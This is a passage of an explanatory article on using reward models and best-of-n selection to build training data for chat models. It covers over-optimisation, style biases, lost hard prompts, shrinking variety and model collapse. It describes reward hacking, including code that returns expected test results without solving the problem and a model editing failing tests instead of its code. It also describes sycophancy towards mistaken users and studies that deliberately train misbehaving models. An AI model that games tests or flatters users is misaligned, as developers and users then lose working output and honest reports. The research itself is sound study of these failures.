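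The formula puts the peak at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain is 0.99 at n = 16 and 1.15 at n = 64, peaks at 1.25 when n is about 1,400, and falls to 1.16 by n = 60,000. The curve is flat around the peak, so a developer who stops well short of it loses little.

Gao and colleagues attribute the two coefficients to different kinds of error. The ordinary winner's curse lowers α, so the gold score climbs more slowly than the reward model's score. The gold score's eventual fall, measured by β, probably comes from responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher long after extra length stops helping.

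Larger reward models had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. Training once on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, whereas training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

This was an idealised experiment. The gold model's labels contained no random mistakes, and it had the same GPT-3 architecture as the models trained on its labels, so they may have shared errors. The gold model also stood in for people, so if annotators overrate confident answers, that error would add to those shown in Gao and colleagues' curves.

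Later work has confirmed the pattern. It has also examined how the gain depends on the number of comparisons, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and selected from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gain from each reward model grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted almost as well, but growth proportional to M or √M clearly didn't fit.

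Their theory gives an upper limit on the gain:

gain ≤ σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the allowed KL divergence, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons cover at most 2M responses, so they can't help anyone find a response better than the best of those. Returns diminish sharply as comparisons are added, and if p is 1, going from a thousand to a million raises the limit by only about 40%. The limit also implies that K and log M should grow together, because sampling far more responses than the labels can support adds risk without any gain.

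Over-optimisation also occurs when the true answer is known. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) tested Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. When a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model picked from 8,192 solutions, accuracy was 5.6% lower than with no selection. A 7-billion-parameter reward model raised accuracy by 13.1% on the same task. DPO has the same problem, although it uses no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that quality, as judged by GPT-4, rises and then falls in a similar way for DPO and related methods.

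### Nearly equal responses

Reward models make most of their mistakes on pairs that people also find hard to rank. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model was much less accurate on close pairs than on clear ones, and Touvron and colleagues report an even steeper drop for its safety reward model.

| Annotator's judgment | Safety model on safety pairs | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
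| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |

Best-of-n selection depends heavily on the lower rows because the top candidates tend to be close together. Two random draws from a normal distribution differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, but the best two of 16 differ by only 0.48.

Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy matters most on clearly different responses. This is reasonable when two responses are equally good, since picking either one does no harm. Annotators also agree less on close pairs, so some of the reward model's apparent errors are really inconsistent labels. The argument is weaker when responses only look equally good. If annotators miss a false sentence in a fluent answer, they may call it "negligibly" different from a correct one, and the reward model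 then learns almost nothing about the difference.

A reward model can also be accurate on clear pairs and still be an unreliable filter. During reinforcement learning, Meta treated responses below a set safety score as unsafe. On Meta's test set, 89% of the responses below this cutoff were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe responses fell below it.

### Biases towards vagueness, jargon and length

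Many reward model errors depend on the style of the response, so they push the selected data toward particular styles, which random errors would not do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured five of these biases: length, structure (such as bulleted lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy.

For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing these two rewrites is fairer than comparing the first with the original answer, because GPT-4o wrote both and any side effects of rewriting should largely cancel out. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three LLM judges.

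The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the vagueness and jargon pairs. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time and the structured version 89.5% of the time. People usually chose the structured version too, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. On the sycophancy pairs, people chose the flattering version about 50% of the time, and the reward models chose it about as often. The LLM judges chose it 75–85% of the time.

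All four reward models were trained on the Skywork preference data, so Bharadwaj and colleagues checked 2,500 of its pairs for the same features. When only one response had a list or similar structure, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The reward models seem to have amplified these tendencies. Across the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with reward model choices.

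The training data is a plausible but incomplete explanation for the bias. A 54.4% majority for jargon is a small imbalance to produce such a strong bias, and some of it may come from the language models used to build the reward models. Because the four reward models shared a training collection, comparing them can't separate these causes. The samples are also small, and all the questions were single-turn and in English.

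### Training against known biases

One remedy is to train the reward model on more pairs in which the biased response loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither response showed a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response, and continued training on the results. They mixed in ordinary human comparisons to keep the training data realistic. Researchers call the edited pairs counterfactual because they show how a response would look with one feature changed.

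After extra training, the reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not favoured either of these features more than people did, so the training overcorrected. Developers therefore need to compare a reward model's preferences with people's before they try to remove a bias.

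They also need to know which biases to look for. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to propose them:

1. The explainer reads two responses and proposes reasons why one of them scored higher, such as "uses more polished language".
2. Another model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one.
3. The reward model scores both rewrites. A reason passes if the first score rises and the second falls.
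4. The researchers train the explainer with DPO, using reasons that passed as the chosen responses and others as the rejected ones.

Even after this training, fewer than half of the proposed reasons passed both tests. But from just 50 response pairs, the researchers identified six suspicious preferences in one reward model, including preferences for padding, repeating the user's details, and branching into neighbouring topics. They built counterfactual pairs from these preferences and continued training three reward models on them. As a control, they trained the same models on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests whether superficial tricks fool a reward model.

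| Reward model | Before | After ordinary data | After counterfactual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary data produced 60–70% of the improvement in each case. But on a second bias test, the targeted pairs raised RM-Mistral-7B's score by 5.5 points, while ordinary data raised it by 1.1. General accuracy rose or fell by less than two points.

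One of the six habits was stating precise uncertainty. In He and colleagues' example, the rewrite adds an invented "80–90% confidence" to an answer, which a reward model should not reward. However, if such ranges always appear in rejected responses, the reward model may learn to penalize honest ones too. Both papers also evaluate the repaired reward models on pairs of responses, which leaves open how much better the training data selected by these models would be.

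### Ensembles and length corrections

A developer can also train several reward models and select responses by the models' average or lowest score. As with annotators' votes, averaging reduces only the errors that the models don't share. In the example with n = 16 and an error of standard deviation 1, averaging four models with independent errors would raise the winner's expected quality from 1.25 to 1.58. If the models share half of the error variance, averaging four of them would raise it to only 1.39, and adding more models couldn't raise it above 1.44.

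Reward models trained on the same preferences will probably have much in common, including any bias towards jargon. Experiments seem to support this. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles of reward models helped, including one whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Length is the easiest bias to correct directly, for example by subtracting a penalty for each extra word. But in the DPO experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length correction did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Training can still exploit other errors after length is corrected. A correction might work better in best-of-n selection, which those experiments didn't test, but the shorter responses selected wouldn't necessarily be more accurate.

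### A smaller n and fresher labels

Sampling fewer responses requires no extra computation and limits the damage from rare, extreme errors. Huang and colleagues derived a limit on how far best-of-n selection can fall short of a good alternative. One part of the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n, because more samples make a good response more likely to be among them. The other part grows with ε√n, where ε is the reward model's typical error on ordinary responses. The best n is therefore larger for more accurate reward models, and halving ε raises it by roughly 60%.

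Nobody knows ε for a particular prompt, so a developer can't calculate the best n in advance. But the flat peak in Gao and colleagues' curve suggests that n doesn't have to be precise, and Xiao and colleagues' chat models didn't improve consistently when n was raised from five to 200. An n between 10 and 64 looks sensible with an ordinary reward model. Using a much larger n is justified only if evidence from people, or from checkable answers, shows that true quality is still rising.

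Fresh human labels address the errors themselves. As the chat model changes, annotators compare its latest responses, and a new reward model trained on those comparisons learns that some of the old winners were bad. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues estimated that covering the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final gold score by βd log k. Four rounds would add about 1.4βd. This corrects only the part of the problem that β measures, and the ordinary winner's curse remains. The estimate also assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and they didn't test it.

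Meta followed this approach with weekly batches of labels for Llama 2. As a check, it also scored the chat models with a second reward model, trained on varied public data, and found no sign that the two reward models' scores were diverging. Touvron and colleagues suggest that the regular updates may explain this. However, GPT-4 gave Llama 2's responses a smaller advantage over ChatGPT's than Meta's own reward models did.

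### Selection rules that allow for uncertainty

Huang and colleagues propose a way to take many samples without betting everything on the highest score. Their rule gives each response the weight

weight = max(0, (score − λ)/β)

and selects responses with probability proportional to their weights. Here β is a setting that the developer chooses, unrelated to Gao and colleagues' coefficient, and λ is a cutoff that makes the weights average 1. The weights grow in a straight line with the score. In the statistical rejection sampling of Liu, Zhao and colleagues they grow exponentially.

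Suppose that 999 of 1,000 responses have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a glitch gives the remaining response, which is ordinary, a score of 10. Best-of-n selection always picks that response. With β = 1, exponential weights pick it 93% of the time and the new rule about 1% of the time. But the new rule favors high scores only weakly, and its other picks average just 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. Setting β to 0.1 raises that average to about 1.9 but also raises the chance of picking the mis-scored response to 9%.

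In this example, a developer would do better to take the best of just 16 responses. The winners would average nearly as much, 1.77, and the sample would include the glitch only 1.6% of the time. But unlike best-of-n selection, the new rule guarantees a minimum level of quality for any fixed β, however many samples the developer takes.

On GSM8K, the rule turned the 5.6% loss with the weakest reward model into a 0.9% gain. With the strongest reward model, it gained 12.4%, slightly less than the 13.1% from best-of-n selection. The researchers used the best β they found but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n selection, so the improvement with the weak model might shrink against a well-chosen n. They say many of the differences weren't statistically significant. They also tested the rule for answering questions, not for building a training dataset.

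### Do reward-model benchmarks predict good selections?

Most developers choose a reward model from a public leaderboard. The benchmarks behind these leaderboards usually measure how often a reward model scores the better response highest in a pair or small group. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, a higher score on RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark of this kind, correlated with worse results after training.

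Newer benchmarks better predict best-of-n results, at least in some areas. *RM-Bench* (2024) includes pairs with subtle errors and varied styles, and reward models that scored higher on it produced larger best-of-n gains in maths and code. Maths and code tasks have checkable answers, and the tests used a single chat model, so the result may not carry over to open-ended advice.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) compared benchmark scores with results from both best-of-n selection and PPO. Reward models from outside the chat model's training pipeline, or trained on other kinds of prompts, did well on the benchmark and in best-of-n selection but lagged in PPO. This suggests that the benchmark is a better guide for selecting data than for reinforcement learning. But among six similar reward models, one that scored 60.0 on the benchmark averaged 53.6 on other tasks through best-of-n selection, while one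 that scored 68.7 averaged 52.4. The benchmark can probably identify a bad reward model, but small differences between high scores are a poor guide to which model will select better responses.

Accuracy is a limited measure of a reward model partly because it counts every mistake equally. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models by reinforcement learning with 13 different reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's true improvement was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. They then stopped counting a wrong ranking as an error if the worse response still scored below the language model's average, because training rarely makes such a response more likely. This revised accuracy usually predicted the improvement better, though still not well.

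Shang and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, but a similar argument applies to best-of-n selection. The dataset doesn't change if the reward model misorders the 14th- and 15th-best of 16 responses, but it gets worse if the model overrates a mediocre response enough for it to win. This fits Pace and colleagues' results, in which one reward model became less accurate on human test pairs while the responses it picked improved.

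The most direct test is to run the selection on a few hundred of the developer's own prompts and have people compare each winner with a random response, without knowing which is which. In the example with equal quality and error, the winner of 16 outscores a fresh response 94% of the time but is truly better only about 83% of the time. A much larger gap between these two rates would be a reason to lower n or relabel. Raters who are swayed by polish and confidence won't expose the same biases in a reward model, so experts should check the facts in some of the winners.

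## What does selection leave out of the dataset?

Selection can damage a dataset even when every score is right. Hard prompts drop out because few of their responses pass, and the responses that remain are more alike than the full set the model wrote. Human feedback has similar gaps. Agreement filters remove disputed pairs, and Nvidia never sent the worst HelpSteer3 responses to its editors. With model outputs, the losses can also build up, because developers train the model on the responses they kept and then sample from it again.

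### How hard prompts disappear

Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 easy prompts correctly 90% of the time and each of 1,000 hard prompts correctly 10% of the time. It writes four responses to each prompt, and a perfect scorer identifies the correct ones. Keeping every correct response gives about 3,600 responses to easy prompts and 400 to hard ones, so the hard half of the prompts supplies a tenth of the data. The probability that all four responses to a hard prompt are wrong is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so about 656 hard prompts are left out of the dataset entirely.

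The table compares this rule with three others.

| Selection rule | Easy prompts left | Hard prompts left | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every correct response | 1,000 | 344 | 4,000 |
| One correct response per prompt | 1,000 | 344 | 1,344 |
| Highest-scoring response to each prompt | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000, of which 656 are wrong |
| One pair per prompt, correct against wrong | 344 | 344 | 688 pairs |

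Keeping one correct response per prompt raises the hard prompts' share of the data to 26%, but still leaves out the hard prompts that have no correct response. Best-of-n selection keeps the balance between easy and hard prompts, but one-third of the answers in the resulting dataset are wrong.

A preference pair needs a correct response and an incorrect one, so the dataset leaves out prompts whose responses are all correct or all incorrect. Prompts that the model gets right about half the time are the most likely to yield a pair. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) describes a filter of this kind, applied before DPO, that removed every question the model had failed in all eight attempts.

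Selection can leave most prompts out of the dataset. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to reorder recommendations. The model generated eight responses to each prompt, and the researchers kept the first valid one that put the correct item at the top. Only 1,940 of the 6,000 prompts (32%) had a response that qualified.

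### Llama 3's code filter and CacheRL's missing tool calls

When Meta filtered coding data for Llama 3, it removed a disproportionate number of difficult prompts. Many responses mixed prose with code that couldn't be run, such as pseudo-code, so Meta used earlier versions of the model to score them. Each response could earn one point for correctness and one for style, and Meta kept only those that earned both. Benchmark results fell, mainly because of the loss of difficult prompts.

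Meta kept the strict standard and had some of the responses to the hardest prompts revised until they met it. It says this gave the best results but publishes no figures. Revision keeps these prompts in the dataset without lowering the standard, but each time a response is resubmitted to the same judge, there is another chance that the judge will wrongly accept it.

Filtering can also change a model's behavior. In *CacheRL*, Islam, Thakur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to use tools such as web search and code execution. They had GPT-5 score each of 1,527 example solutions out of five and kept the 673 that scored at least three. These averaged 1.5 tool calls each, compared with 8.1 in the original training data. Training on the curated examples alone improved the model's answers, but the model used a tool on only 52% of tasks, down from 83%. Training on both sets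 together restored tool use and kept the improvement.

GPT-5's grading doesn't explain the whole gap in length, because Islam and colleagues had already limited the pool to examples with five calls or fewer. But any filter on the final result favours short tasks. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a two-step task succeeds 90% of the time and an eight-step task 66%.

### Extra samples for hard prompts

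A developer can recover many hard prompts by sampling more. At a 10% success rate, going from 4 samples to 16 cuts the share of lost prompts from 66% to 19%, and 64 samples cut it to 0.1%. Easy prompts don't need this, so *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) proposes giving harder maths problems far more attempts, for example 2, 10 or 100 depending on difficulty. Adjusting the number of attempts to each prompt can require relatively few extra samples. In the example with 2,000 prompts, sampling each prompt until the first correct response would take about 11,000 samples, compared with 8,000 for four each.

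Some prompts are faulty and so have no correct response. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by Alibaba's Qwen Team on how to score AI-written code, reports that tasks a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it solved often. Some instructions relied on private Slack discussions, and some tests required the program to reproduce a typo. A hundred attempts at such a task would mostly waste compute.

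Extra attempts also let in more false passes. Suppose the tests accept 2% of incorrect solutions. False passes then make up about 0.2% of the accepted solutions when the model succeeds 90% of the time, 15% when it succeeds 10% of the time, and two-thirds when it succeeds 1% of the time.

### Why a good ranker can be a poor filter

Selecting by threshold compares scores across prompts, while best-of-n selection only ranks responses to the same prompt. A judge can be good at one kind of comparison and bad at the other. In a hypothetical example, a model writes two programs for each of two tasks, and two judges score each program out of ten.

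| Program | Hidden tests passed | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A, first program | 90% | 9 | 8 |
| Task A, second program | 80% | 8 | 8 |
| Task B, first program | 30% | 9 | 5 |
| Task B, second program | 20% | 8 | 5 |

Judge 1 identifies the better program for each task, but a threshold of 8 on its scores keeps all four programs, which pass 55% of the tests on average. Judge 2 can't tell the two programs for a task apart, but the same threshold keeps only the programs for task A, which pass 85% on average.

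The Qwen Team found a mild version of this when it compared LLM judges on programs that models had written from scratch. The judge that was much better at ranking programs had no visible advantage at filtering them. Qwen 3.7 Plus picked the best of up to four programs 67.3% of the time, compared with 54.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the programs that DeepSeek scored at 8 or more had a slightly higher average test score than those that Qwen scored at 8 or more (0.611 against 0.595). Each judge scored fewer than 130 programs that high, so the difference could be chance.

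Stricter thresholds gave better programs but far fewer of them. At a threshold of 8, the four judges each kept between 118 and 139 programs, with average test scores of about 0.6. At 10, the averages rose to 0.72–0.80, but each judge kept only 18 to 30 programs.

The Qwen Team then tested whether filtering was worth the lost data. It fine-tuned a model on programs a judge had scored 8 or higher, on a random sample of the same size, and on the whole collection.

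| Training data | Examples | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.41 |
| Random sample | 9,139 | 21.61 |
| Filtered | 9,139 | 23.52 |
| Everything | 19,050 | 24.75 |

The filtered data beat a random sample of the same size by 1.9 points, but training on everything did better still. The model trained on everything also trained for longer, 600 steps against 426. Its score fell from 23.14 at step 300 to 21.15 at step 450, then rose to 24.75. Because scores can move that much between checkpoints, the 1.9-point lead is weak evidence that filtering helped. The result fits the common-sense view that filtering helps most when a developer can't train on everything.

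Even bad examples can contain useful material, such as a sensible search of the code during a failed attempt to fix a bug. Another experiment in *The Verification Horizon* labelled passages of coding conversations by whether the user had approved of them. Ordinary SFT on all passages averaged 41.8% on three coding benchmarks. Leaving the rejected passages out of training lowered the average to 37.2%, while giving them 80% of the normal weight raised it to 44.4%. But a weight of 50% gave the worst result, 35.1%, which is hard to explain, so the exact weights don't deserve much trust.

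### Fewer ways of answering

Selection can also reduce the variety of responses to the prompts it keeps. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often on a type of maths problem, and method A works 80% of the time and method B 60%. Method A accounts for 57% of the correct solutions. If training changes how often the model uses each method but not how well each works, A's share reaches 81% after five rounds of selection and training, and 95% after ten. Average accuracy improves, but the model now rarely uses method B, which may be the only method that solves some problems.

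*B-STAR* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tracked this kind of loss in Mistral-7B, a small open model. In each of nine rounds, the model wrote 32 solutions to each maths problem and trained on the correct ones. Its accuracy on a single attempt improved, though by less and less, while the proportion of distinct equations among its correct solutions fell sharply. The chance that at least one of many attempts would be correct rose at first, then fell almost to the level of a model trained only on the original solutions. The later rounds seem to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, without helping it solve new ones. According to Zeng and colleagues, earlier projects of this kind had levelled off after three to five rounds.

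Variety held up much better when the researchers scored each step of the solution as well as the final answer. They suspect that selecting on the final answer alone favours similar lines of reasoning. Their method, B-STAR, also readjusts the sampling temperature and the score threshold in each round, using a measure that accounts for both the number and the proportion of correct responses. Both matter because keeping two responses that are both correct gives a clean but tiny dataset, while keeping 64 of which 16 are correct gives more good examples but also 48 bad ones. B-STAR outperformed versions with fixed settings on maths, coding and common-sense questions.

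A loss of variety may be easy to miss in ordinary prose. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) cites research in which repeated training on a model's own output reduced the variety of its words and sentence structures more than that of its meanings. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (2026) similarly reports that self-training erodes complex syntax while amplifying surface features. A developer who only checks whether the responses still cover the same topics would probably miss these changes.

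Meta noticed by reading Llama 2's outputs that the model had become worse at rhyming. Selection can choose only from responses the latest model writes, so once a skill weakens, the next round has worse examples of it. This is probably why adding back the best samples from earlier versions helped.

### What theory predicts for repeated rounds

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when each model in a series trains only on selected outputs of the previous one. A user or reward model picks one of every K outputs, with probability proportional to e^reward. This rule extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options.

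When K is large, each round multiplies the probability of every output by e^reward, then rescales. After t rounds the factor is e^(t × reward). This is the formula from the derivation of DPO, with β equal to 1/t. Each extra round therefore weakens the constraint keeping the model close to the starting model, even though the developer hasn't changed any setting.

Small differences in reward eventually become decisive. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. The first makes up 73% of the pair after 10 rounds and 99.3% after 50. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the improvement in each round:

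increase in average e^r ≥ ((K − 1)/K) × variance of e^r / e^(r_max)

where r is the reward and r_max is the highest reward the original model can reach. The guaranteed improvement is proportional to the variance, so selection works by using up differences in quality. In the long run the average reaches its maximum and the variance falls to zero.

However, outputs with exactly the same reward keep their relative shares. If every correct maths solution scores 1, the theory predicts that variety among correct solutions will survive, but Zeng and colleagues didn't observe this. The theory assumes a model that learns perfectly from unlimited data. A real model trains on a few dozen solutions per problem, and it may learn the most reliable method without becoming correct every time, as in the example with methods A and B.

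### How much outside data prevents collapse?

The usual remedy is to mix in data from a fixed outside source in every round. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model then stays within a fixed distance of that source, provided that selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data:

KL ≤ −log(1 − λ(K − 1))

where λ is the ratio of selected outputs to outside data. With K = 4, selected outputs must stay below 25%. The limit on the distance is 1.39 if they make up 20% and 0.41 if they make up 10%. With K = 16, they must stay below 6.25%. The average e^reward still ends up higher than at the start.

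Many chat models train mostly on model-written responses, far outside these limits. Staying within the limits is sufficient to prevent collapse but not necessary, so these models won't necessarily collapse. Ferbach and colleagues also trained an image generator on its own output, keeping one image in 20. When a third of the training data was selected images and the rest was real photographs, the ten image classes stayed roughly balanced.

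In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) also accounted for users' tastes drifting towards whatever the model shows them. In their simulation, users initially preferred aeroplanes and their tastes drifted slightly. When the generator trained only on selected images, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of its output to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When users initially preferred cats, cats took over instead. In both cases, the classes stayed close to balanced when 90% of each round's data was real.

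These experiments are more useful than the accompanying theorem, which guarantees a single stable outcome if the share of selected images is small enough. At the preference strength used in the experiments, that share would have to be below about one in ten billion. However, most of the experiments were run only once.

Wei and colleagues also found that the choice of real data matters as well as the amount. Four classes were expensive to collect, and the team wanted each to make up at least 8% of the output after 20 rounds.

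| Real data added in each round | Share of training data | Output share of the four classes | Collection cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten classes equally | 50% | 5.9–7.7% each | 41,000 |
| All ten classes equally | 80% | 9.7–11.3% each | 65,600 |
| Mix designed to protect the four classes | 33% | 8.4–11.3% each | 44,043 |

The designed mix met the target with much less real data. A chat developer could likewise spend a limited budget for human-written responses on the kinds of prompts that selection tends to remove.

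For language models, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that adding 10% real data in each round generally improved performance, especially when a single model trained on its own output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that the safe share of synthetic data depends on the task, and recommends tracking the variety of outputs and returning to an earlier checkpoint if variety falls. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) cites research in which adding new synthetic data to the old data worked better than replacing the old data. In the image experiments in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a limited amount of real data didn't protect a model from people who deliberately selected bad outputs.

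Human preference labels don't count as outside data in these theories, because people who choose between a model's responses are only doing the selecting. Collecting more labels doesn't bring back responses the model no longer produces, but adding human-written responses can.

Chat models have some protection that the simulations lack. Meta used five versions for Llama 2 and six rounds for Llama 3, rather than 20 or 50. It also went back to the base model for each round, so narrowness could pass between rounds through the data but not through the weights. People also wrote many of the prompts, which keeps the questions varied even if the answers become more alike.

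### When a model trains on its own code

Training a model on a random sample of its own outputs should achieve very little. SFT makes the responses in a dataset more likely, but a random sample already contains each response about as often as the model writes it. The updates therefore cancel out on average, leaving only noise from the limited sample size.

The losses from filtering aren't a reason to stop filtering, because training on unfiltered outputs can make a model worse. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on 1,181 of its own attempts at long tasks. The model's average benchmark score fell sharply to 0.205 when the attempts were unfiltered, but rose to 0.421 with the same number of filtered attempts.

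Meta saw similar results when training models to write code. Its 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models improved significantly when trained on data from a larger, more capable model. Meta had no such model to generate data for its largest one, with 405 billion parameters, and training it on its own code didn't help and sometimes made it worse.

Meta then added information that the model couldn't supply itself, namely what happened when the code ran:

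1. The model wrote programming problems inspired by random snippets of real code, which kept the topics varied.
2. It wrote a solution to each problem.
3. Automatic tools checked the solution for errors such as bad syntax and undefined variables.
4. The model wrote tests, and Meta ran the solution against them.
5. If anything failed, the model received the error messages and tried again.
6. Meta kept only the conversations in which the final code passed every check.

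Meta's process of generating, testing and revising code produced about a million conversations. Around 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. Keeping only solutions that passed on the first attempt would have discarded these, probably including solutions to many of the harder problems. Passing also didn't guarantee that the code was right, because after a failed test the model could change the test instead of the code. Meta doesn't report how much the 405-billion-parameter model gained from the data.

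## Can selection strengthen traits that nobody asked for?

Suppose a model learned much of what it knows about cooking from one careful website that gave every quantity in ounces. The model's best recipes will tend to use ounces. Converting a recipe to grams would not change its score from the reward model. But if a developer keeps the highest-scoring recipes, they will use ounces more often than the model's recipes normally do, and the next model will learn to use ounces more often.

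This differs from a reward model's bias towards jargon, where the jargon itself raises the score. Bharadwaj and colleagues could detect that bias by adding jargon to a response and comparing the scores. The same test would not reveal a problem with the recipes, because the use of ounces is correlated with quality but doesn't itself raise the score.

### From a correlation to a larger share

Suppose half of a model's responses have some trait. Scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both groups, but responses with the trait score one standard deviation higher on average. The developer samples two responses to each prompt and keeps the higher-scoring one. Both have the trait a quarter of the time, and neither has it another quarter of the time. In the remaining half, the response with the trait scores higher 76% of the time. The trait's share of the selected data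 is therefore 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.76, or about 63%.

With best-of-4 selection, the trait's share is about 74%, and with best-of-16 it is about 86%. Even a small n can have a large effect over several rounds. If each new model reproduced the trait's new share and nothing else changed, five rounds of best-of-2 would raise that share from 50% to 96%.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, prove that if the fraction of responses with a trait at a given score never falls as the score rises, best-of-n selection makes the trait at least as common as before, and a larger n never makes it rarer. Conversely, if the fraction never rises with the score, neither selection nor a larger n makes the trait more common. This is because a larger n raises the winning score, and the fraction at that score is the chance that the winner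 has the trait. In the example, if responses without the trait score 0 on average, the fraction is 50% at a score of 0.5, 82% at 2 and 92% at 3.

The rule gives no answer when the curve rises and then falls. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an exact formula that covers any shape:

change in share = n × Cov( trait, u^(n−1) )

Here "trait" is 1 for responses that have it and 0 for the rest, u is a response's rank from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two quantities tend to rise together. For n = 2, the formula reduces to 2p(1 − p) times the gap in average rank between responses with and without the trait, where p is the trait's share before selection. In the example, the average ranks are 0.63 and 0.37, so the change is 2 × 0.25 × 0.26, or 13 percentage points. If p is 0, the change is zero, because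 selection can't introduce a trait that none of the samples have.

This argument also applies to harmful traits. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that choosing responses for their quality can also spread a bias that accompanies that quality.

### Agreement with mistaken users

Whether sycophancy raises a response's score depends on the prompt. Shapira and colleagues took questions with known answers and added a wrong suggestion from the user, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsements had the higher average score. As n grew, best-of-n selection made responses more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

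The researchers had instructed the model to agree or disagree, so these responses may differ from spontaneous ones. But the score gaps in one model's responses still predicted the direction of change in another model's, which makes the result more convincing.

It also suggests that averages can be misleading. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the flattering response about half the time, as people did. But a reward model with no overall preference for agreement could still favour it on a third of prompts, and a developer who mostly used such prompts would get a more sycophantic dataset.

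Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing any response that endorses a false belief, with a penalty just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level. They didn't test this. The method requires an automatic way to detect when a response agrees with a false belief, which is difficult when the response only hints at agreement.

### Retraining models that already misbehave

Africa and Mani tested what happens when a model with a known fault trains on its own selected outputs. They fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to misbehave in one of four ways:

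- Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for instance by writing code that returns the expected test results without solving the problem.
- Sycophancy here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to a maths problem. The models picked up the habit from about 20 examples in which the user was right.
- Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour on many subjects after narrow training, in this case on risky financial advice.
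- The spurious correlation was a tendency to rate restaurant reviews as positive if they mentioned the ambiance.

Most of the study concerned seven methods for making a model more consistent with itself, such as keeping whichever of three responses the model assigns the highest probability. The researchers also ran ordinary best-of-n selection with an external reward model, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series. Each misbehaving model wrote several responses to each new prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the response that the reward model scored highest. They did this with four models and five random seeds, for a total of 20 runs per behaviour. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on a single response to each prompt, with no selection.

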